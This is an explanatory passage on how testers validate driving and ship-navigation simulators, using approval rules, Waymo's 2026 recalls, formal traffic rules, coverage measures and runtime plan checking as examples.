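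Testers can also use scale models, which are cheaper and safer than ships. To make the waves behave correctly, they must reduce speeds and times by the square root of the scale. A 1:25 model of a 100 m ship is 4 m long, and a turn that takes the ship 100 seconds takes the model 20. The model's computer and sensors don't speed up by the same factor, so a delay of one second on the model corresponds to five seconds on the ship. Water friction also scales differently from waves, which affects how the hull and rudder respond. A model trial can therefore help validate a simulator of the model, but testers need some full-scale measurements before applying the result to the ship.

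### How testers validate a simulator

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not another. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that an environment suitable for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Testers therefore need to decide first what they will use the results for and in which conditions.

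Testers then run the same software through matched scenarios in simulation and in reality, and judge both by the same formula. They should repeat each scenario, because results vary from run to run in both settings. They should also rerun the simulation with the starting positions and timings measured on the track. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of a dummy that started late for an error in the simulator.

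The differences between matched runs determine how large a margin a simulated pass needs. Suppose the requirement is a distance of more than 2.5 m. In 20 matched scenarios, the real distance is on average 0.4 m smaller than the simulated one, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the differences follow a bell curve, a real distance will be less than about 1.3 m below the simulated one in 95% of similar scenarios, and less than about 0.5 m above it in 95%. That gives three possible verdicts:

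| Simulated distance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| more than 3.8 m | pass |
| 2.0 to 3.8 m | unresolved |
| less than 2.0 m | fail |

A more accurate simulator would narrow the middle band, but improving the simulator isn't worth much effort if few scenarios fall into that band. The limits also apply only to scenarios similar to the matched ones, so differences measured at 30 km/h on a dry track can't be used to set a tolerance for a wet motorway.

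Running the simulation thousands more times doesn't correct a wrong tyre model. Agreement between two simulators is also weak evidence if both rely on the same assumptions.

Testers can replace simulated parts with real ones step by step:

| Set-up | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | the driving software | faults in the software's decisions |
| Hardware in the loop | the onboard computer or other electronics as well | delays and limits of the hardware |
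| Vehicle in the loop | the moving vehicle, with simulated surroundings | errors in the model of brakes, steering and tyres |
| Mixed reality | the vehicle and its sensors, with some simulated objects | the effects of sensor noise and lighting |
| Track test | everything except most other road users | all of these, in that day's conditions |

*Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes a system that lets a real car drive among simulated traffic. A radio link sends the car's movements to a simulator, where a "shadow" vehicle copies them. Its tests include real vehicle dynamics and an unreliable radio connection, both of which purely virtual tests often leave out.

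None of these set-ups shows how ordinary people would react to the vehicle, because the other road users on a track are usually dummies, robots or staff who know about the test. Testers have to observe natural reactions on public roads or waters, where they can't deliberately create dangerous situations.

### Where to spend physical tests

Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half day for about 25 runs. Because testing takes this much time and labor, testers have to choose scenarios carefully. The most informative scenarios are those with an unresolved verdict and those where results differ between repeated simulations or between two simulators.

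Testers also need to repeat on the track some scenarios that the planner passed comfortably in simulation, preferably chosen at random. If they repeat only simulated failures, they can find false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of simulated passes would fail in reality, they need to repeat 59 randomly chosen passes without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes, or 120 half days at the rate that Fremont and colleagues achieved, so track tests are a practical way to rule out frequent simulator errors but not occasional ones.

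In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms and missed failures separately, since a single agreement rate doesn't show which error is more common. They also propose testing whether adaptive methods for choosing physical tests work better than random choice. A change to the planner, a sensor model or the vehicle can invalidate earlier comparisons, but developers have no established way to determine which ones they must repeat.

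### What approval bodies require

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its original text accepts simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it.
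- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the driving system and its operational design domain.

The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulation that produced data for certification and be able to trace those data to the right version. It must also document how it validated the models and which acceptance thresholds it used. The approval authority examines these documents, and the outcome defines the limits within which the simulation may support the assessment. Limiting the simulation in this way resembles setting a tolerance for each use. For example, results from a simulator accepted for motorway cut-ins would not automatically count as evidence about pedestrians at night.

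The regulation also lists tests with physical targets, where relevant to the system's design domain. In these tests, a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist target crosses at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. The cut-in tests must include some in which a collision is avoidable and some in which it isn't.

The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Errors in the evidence for such a system could now affect far more vehicles.

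The UN regulation on automated driving that the vehicle standards forum approved in June 2026 can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

A companion UN text, the Global Technical Regulation, requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to present the results in a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Virtual test tools must meet what UN News describes as strict credibility criteria. An amendment proposed on 10 June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Draft guidance from May 2026 explains how to assess the credibility of simulation but adds no new obligations.

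Both UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This lets a manufacturer choose methods that suit its system, including falsification. It also means that individual assessors must rely largely on their own judgement to decide whether a simulator is good enough, and they may reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

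Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, also uses simulation. According to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the Euro NCAP protocol checks the simulation model against physical tests and permits the assumption of perfect perception. A good result therefore supports the rating the protocol was designed for, but not a claim that the car detects pedestrians reliably.

At sea, simulation alone doesn't satisfy the IMO's non-mandatory MASS Code, which also calls for tests of components and complete systems. Ships also need approval from a classification society, an organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. DNV, one of the largest, publishes a recommended practice on the assurance of simulation models. DNV employee Melih Akdağ co-wrote the co-simulation study by Sitorus and colleagues. The study's method could suit independent assessors because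 it works without access to the supplier's code. They would still need measurements from the real equipment to check that the supplier's model behaves the same way.

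## What the rules and scenario sets leave out

Even a perfectly realistic simulator runs only the scenarios that a person or program has put into it, and it detects only the harms that a formula forbids. If the scenario set contains no floods, the planner is never tested on them. Even when floods are included, a car can drive slowly into deep water and still pass the test if the formulas cover only collisions, lanes and speed. Flooded roads and closed lanes are familiar hazards, yet both led Waymo to recall its cars in 2026.

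### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away without injuring anyone (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026. According to its report to the US road safety agency (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. Detection therefore worked at least in part, but the car then made the wrong decision. Perception may still have contributed, because the software also has to estimate the water's depth. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

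On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

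### Closed freeway lanes

The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. None of the incidents caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

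In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo gives two possible reasons, which may both apply: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second would be a planning failure. The public report leaves the field for the cause blank and doesn't show how many of the seven cars had each problem.

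Waymo took its cars off freeways and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The problem recurred between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents, again without a collision, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned them from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective action, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide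 and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### What the recalls show about testing

Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The recalls show that simulation at that scale did not prevent failures in familiar kinds of situation, but not that Waymo had left those situations out of its simulations. In February, two months before the San Antonio incident, the company listed a flooded street among the scenes its new world model could generate.

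A developer can simulate floods and still have this fault for several reasons. The tests may have covered shallow water or slow streets but not deep water on a 40 mph road. The simulator may have treated deep water as passable. Or the tests may have reproduced the behaviour correctly but counted slowing down as a success. The first problem calls for more scenarios, the second for a better simulator and the third for a different formula. Waymo's public filings don't show which applies.

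The recalls also don't contradict Waymo's low crash rate. The closed-lane events involved no collisions, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. By June, its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have driven at least 23 million miles during the 40 days of the autumn incidents, or about 2 million miles per incident. But most of those miles were probably on surface streets. To judge how well the cars handle closures, we would need to know how many they encountered and avoided.

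Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a situation that causes one car to fail can cause the next to fail too, whereas a hundred human drivers would not usually all make the same mistake. A calculation that treats entries on the same day as independent failures will therefore understate the uncertainty of the failure rate.

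### Harms that the formulas allow

A formula can mention a hazard and still permit the harm. Suppose a tester writes the rule

G(deep water ahead → F[0,4] speed < 5 m/s),

so that a car must slow to below 5 m/s within four seconds of detecting deep water. A car that slows to 3 m/s and then drives in passes with a robustness of +2. A falsification program would have no reason to explore this scenario further. The rule should instead require the car's distance to the deep water to stay above zero. That requires a definition of "deep", since stopping for every puddle would create its own danger.

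Cones cause a different problem, because a rule that sets a minimum distance from every object treats a row of cones as separate obstacles. If the cones are far enough apart, a car can pass between two of them and keep the required distance from both. The tester therefore has to define the closed lane itself as an area and specify how the software should recognise it from cones, signs or a parked truck.

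Waymo's other recall in November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Waymo hasn't published the rule its software used, but a plausible formula would allow this mistake:

G(stop signal visible → car stopped).

When a van passes in front of the officer, the signal is no longer visible and the rule no longer applies. A safer version uses "until":

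G(stop signal visible → (car stopped U officer signals go)).

Now the car must stay stopped even while the officer is hidden. But if the officer leaves without waving the car on, the car must wait forever, so this version needs another exception.

Failures can also arise when two sensible aims conflict. In the Bay Area, avoiding other hazards may have taken priority over staying out of the construction zone. Before a December 2025 recall, Waymo's cars were moving off while school buses were stopped. The remedy stopped the software from prioritising "moving to avoid impeding vehicles", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Testing one rule at a time can miss such faults. A planner with 30 rules has 435 pairs of rules that might conflict, and each pair needs a scenario in which the car can't easily satisfy both.

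### How testers measure coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have included. Testers define the set in several ways:

| Measure | Full coverage means | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | at least one run for every combination of chosen values | quantities that nobody made a parameter, and failures that occur only between grid points |
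| Combinations of conditions | every pair, or every group of three, occurs in some test | failures that need more conditions at once |
| Crash types | at least one test of each type | dangerous events that don't end in a crash |
| Ontology | every class of road, weather and object occurs in some test | classes that are not listed, and differences within a class |

An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain and the relations between them.

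The coverage percentage depends on the list of parameters as much as on the tests. The junction scenario from *SceML* had 605 combinations of lane width, car speed and bicycle speed, so a tester who runs all 605 has full coverage. If a colleague then adds water depth, with five possible values including zero, there are 3,025 combinations, and the same tests of the same planner cover 20%. The tester could not have learned from the earlier figure of 100% that water depth was missing from the list.

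Testing every pair of values from different conditions takes far fewer tests than testing every full combination. Ten conditions with four values each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, full combinations. They form only 45 pairs of conditions, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. These tests would find a fault that needs both a flooded lane and a 40 mph road, but they could miss one that also needs darkness.

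A list of crash types would not have included Waymo's cars entering closed lanes, because the cars didn't hit anything. An ontology of American roads would surely include flooding and construction zones, but a single test on a slow street with a few centimetres of water could count as covering "flooded road". Waymo's recall concerned faster roads, so that test might well have missed the fault.

Measures based on the planner's code, like those in *SafePlanner*, have a similar limit. If nobody wrote a branch for deciding whether water is too deep, tests can run every existing branch without revealing the missing one.

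### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many others that have not yet appeared. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing.

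Suppose a fleet has recorded 50,000 unusual encounters and engineers have sorted them into types. If 200 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

200 / 50,000 = 0.4%.

A fleet with 10,000 unusual encounters a week should then expect about 40 of a new type in the following week.

The estimate applies only to encounters drawn from the same conditions. It can't be calculated from scenarios that engineers chose, and a fleet that has driven only in dry cities can't use its records to predict what it will meet in a wet one. The estimate also depends on how engineers define the types. If they class puddles and floods together as "water on the road", the first flood won't count as new. It doesn't indicate how dangerous the new types will be, so the 0.4% could be almost entirely odd but harmless vehicles.

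Testers can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list drawn up by experts by adapting a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams list hazards separately. Suppose the first team lists 60, the second lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team then found two thirds of the first team's hazards. If its 50 hazards are also two thirds of all hazards, the total is 75. The combined list contains 70, so about five are missing.

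Estimating the number of missing hazards from the overlap between two teams' lists assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated. But both teams will think of the obvious hazards and may overlook the same obscure ones, especially if they have similar training. The overlap is then too large, so the estimate is too low. The method is most useful as a warning when the lists barely overlap, because many hazards are then probably missing from both.

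### Several ships at once

Scenario sets for ships have larger gaps. Müller and colleagues tested encounters between two power-driven vessels on the open sea, and most of the formal rules cover only such encounters.

With one other ship, own ship can be in five kinds of encounter. It must give way in three of them: some crossings, head-on encounters and when overtaking. It must stand on in the other two, when it is being overtaken or when the other ship has to give way in a crossing. With several other ships, the number of possible mixtures grows:

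| Other ships | Possible mixtures | Mixtures with duties both to give way and to stand on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 3 | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| 4 | 70 | 50 (71%) |

These counts leave out distances, timing and the other ships' duties to each other, and they don't measure how often each mixture occurs at sea. They do show that potentially conflicting duties become the norm as traffic gets denser. A test set of two-ship encounters contains none of these potential conflicts.

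When own ship has to give way to one ship and stand on for another, it can sometimes still obey every rule, for example by dealing with one ship before the other comes close. In other cases no manoeuvre complies with every rule, and the tester needs a requirement for the least bad outcome. The regulations don't rank the two duties, so navigators have to judge whether the planner's choice was reasonable.

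### Sailing boats, fishing boats and narrow channels

The crossing rule applies only when both vessels are power-driven. Rule 18 of the COLREGs generally requires a power-driven vessel to keep out of the way of vessels that are sailing, fishing, unable to manoeuvre normally or restricted by their work. Suppose a yacht under sail approaches own ship from the port side on a collision course. A formula written for power-driven vessels would treat own ship as the stand-on vessel and pass a planner that holds its course towards the yacht, even though Rule 18 requires own ship to give way.

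If the yacht starts its engine, it legally becomes a power-driven vessel and has to give way to own ship. The planner has to detect this change from a small signal that skippers often forget to display, or from how the yacht moves. A fishing boat has priority only while using gear that restricts its ability to manoeuvre. A planner that receives every vessel's type from the simulator can obey these rules perfectly in tests and still fail at sea because it can't identify which rule applies.

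Confined waters change the duties again. Under Rule 9, sailing boats and vessels shorter than 20 m must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside a narrow channel. The open-sea formula can even require a dangerous turn. If own ship travels at 5 m/s and turns 20 degrees to starboard, it moves sideways at

5 × sin 20° ≈ 1.7 m/s.

If the ship starts 60 m from the edge of the channel, it leaves the channel after about 35 seconds, but the crossing formula allows 180 seconds to end the collision course. A test for such waters needs the water depth, the channel width and a rule against running aground. The formula, which describes two ships on the open sea, includes none of these.

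### Ships that break the rules

Müller and colleagues search only scenarios in which own ship must give way and the adversarial ship obeys the rules, so they never test the planner against a ship that fails to give way when it should.

Such a test leaves little time. Suppose own ship heads north at 5 m/s, and another ship, 1,000 m to the west and 1,000 m to the north, heads east at the same speed. The ships will meet after 200 seconds, and the other ship has to give way. If it doesn't, own ship can turn 90 degrees to starboard so that both head east and the distance between them stops shrinking. After t seconds that distance is √2 × (1000 − 5t) m. To keep 500 m apart, own ship must turn by

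t = (1000 − 500/√2) / 5 ≈ 129 s.

The crossing formula gives a give-way vessel 120 seconds to make its turn. A planner that waits out the full 120 seconds has nine seconds left, which is too little time for a real ship to complete a 90-degree turn. The requirement for the stand-on vessel therefore has to allow earlier action, as Rule 17 does.

Testers can construct these scenarios by giving the other ship a specific fault, such as turning a minute late, turning to port instead of starboard, or not reacting at all. They then check that a reasonable response would still have avoided the collision. They can learn how planners handle each fault, but they have to judge how many faults to include, because AIS archives are a poor source for how often crews make each one.

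### Adding incidents to the test set

After an incident, a developer can reconstruct it in simulation and run it against every later version of the planner. This prevents the same fault from returning unnoticed, but a few incidents say little about a whole class of situations. Suppose Waymo's 13 spring incidents had been a random sample of freeway closures and the updated software had passed simulations of all of them. The true failure rate r could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, because

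(1 − r)¹³ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.21.

The cars had failed in all of the incidents, so the incidents weren't a random sample, and even this limit may not apply to other closures. Developers also need variations of each incident, such as different cone spacing, missing signs, night work or a police car in place of a barrier.

The school-bus recall shows the risk of relying on a fix. Waymo updated the software of all affected cars in November 2025, after 12 citations that autumn. A year later, the regulator began investigating whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations that prompted the investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

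Training a planner on an incident doesn't guarantee that it will still handle that incident later. In Müller and colleagues' training pool, new scenarios replace the oldest, so each stays for about 83,000 of the 5 million training steps. This keeps training focused on the planner's current weaknesses, but developers need a separate, permanent set of scenarios to check that old faults have not returned.

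### Checking plans while the vehicle drives

Some faults will remain after testing, so developers also check the planner's decisions on the road. In its August 2026 article, Waymo describes an onboard validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

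Such a layer can catch a planning error in a situation that no tester thought of. For example, it can reject a path through a pedestrian regardless of why the planner proposed it. But it can only prevent harms that its rules forbid, so a layer without a rule about deep water would approve a slow drive into a flood. It also depends on accurate detection. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, and a check that used the same detections would have treated the ramp as open. Waymo calls its layer independent but doesn't explain whether it has its own means of detecting objects.

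The closed-lane incidents of October and November happened after Waymo published that description. The layer was presumably running by then, so either it did not detect that those paths were violations or its response did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes. Waymo hasn't published how many mistakes the layer has prevented, so the incidents alone don't show how well it works.

False alarms limit how strict a layer can be. Suppose it checks ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car has a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph drives for 160,000 hours and has about 5,800 false alarms. If each one makes a car brake hard, the layer creates a new hazard. A developer can loosen the rules to reduce false alarms, but the layer will then miss more real errors.

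The layer also needs a safe alternative to the rejected path. Stopping works on many streets but can be dangerous on a freeway or in rising water. This is partly why restricting where the cars drive, as Waymo did after the flood and the construction-zone entries, can be more dependable than checking each plan. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But restrictions shrink the service, and those based on weather and maps work only if the operator identifies the dangerous places in time.

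### Limiting a planner to compliant actions

Developers can also build the check into a learned planner. In their 2024 paper on provable rule compliance at sea, Krasowski and Althoff let a planner choose only from actions that a program has verified, a technique known as action masking. At each decision, the program identifies the type of encounter, predicts where the other ship could go and works out which available actions comply with the formal rules.

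Suppose a planner assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% to five actions, and the first two would break the give-way rule. The program sets the first two probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to 50%, 33% and 17%. The planner can still learn which compliant action brings it to its destination fastest, but it can't select a forbidden one, even early in training when its choices are mostly random.

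In Krasowski and Althoff's simulations of critical encounters, the restricted planner always obeyed the formal rules and never collided. Planners without the restriction often broke rules and collided even after training, including those penalized for violations. This is a much stronger result than a high pass rate because the compliance comes from the planner's design, not from the testers' choice of scenarios.

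The proof covers only two power-driven vessels on the open sea, and it assumes that own ship knows the other's position and speed and that both ships move as the model predicts. With several ships, there may be no compliant action, and a method that only removes non-compliant actions would then leave none to choose from. A developer would have to add a ranking of the rules or an emergency manoeuvre, and the original proof would not cover either.

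The proof also depends on every choice made in the formulas. If they treat a yacht under sail as a power-driven vessel, the planner will reliably hold its course when it should give way. A test that uses the same formulas will show perfect compliance, since the planner can't choose anything they forbid. Testing such a planner requires an independent standard, for example encounters that experienced navigators have judged without seeing the formulas.
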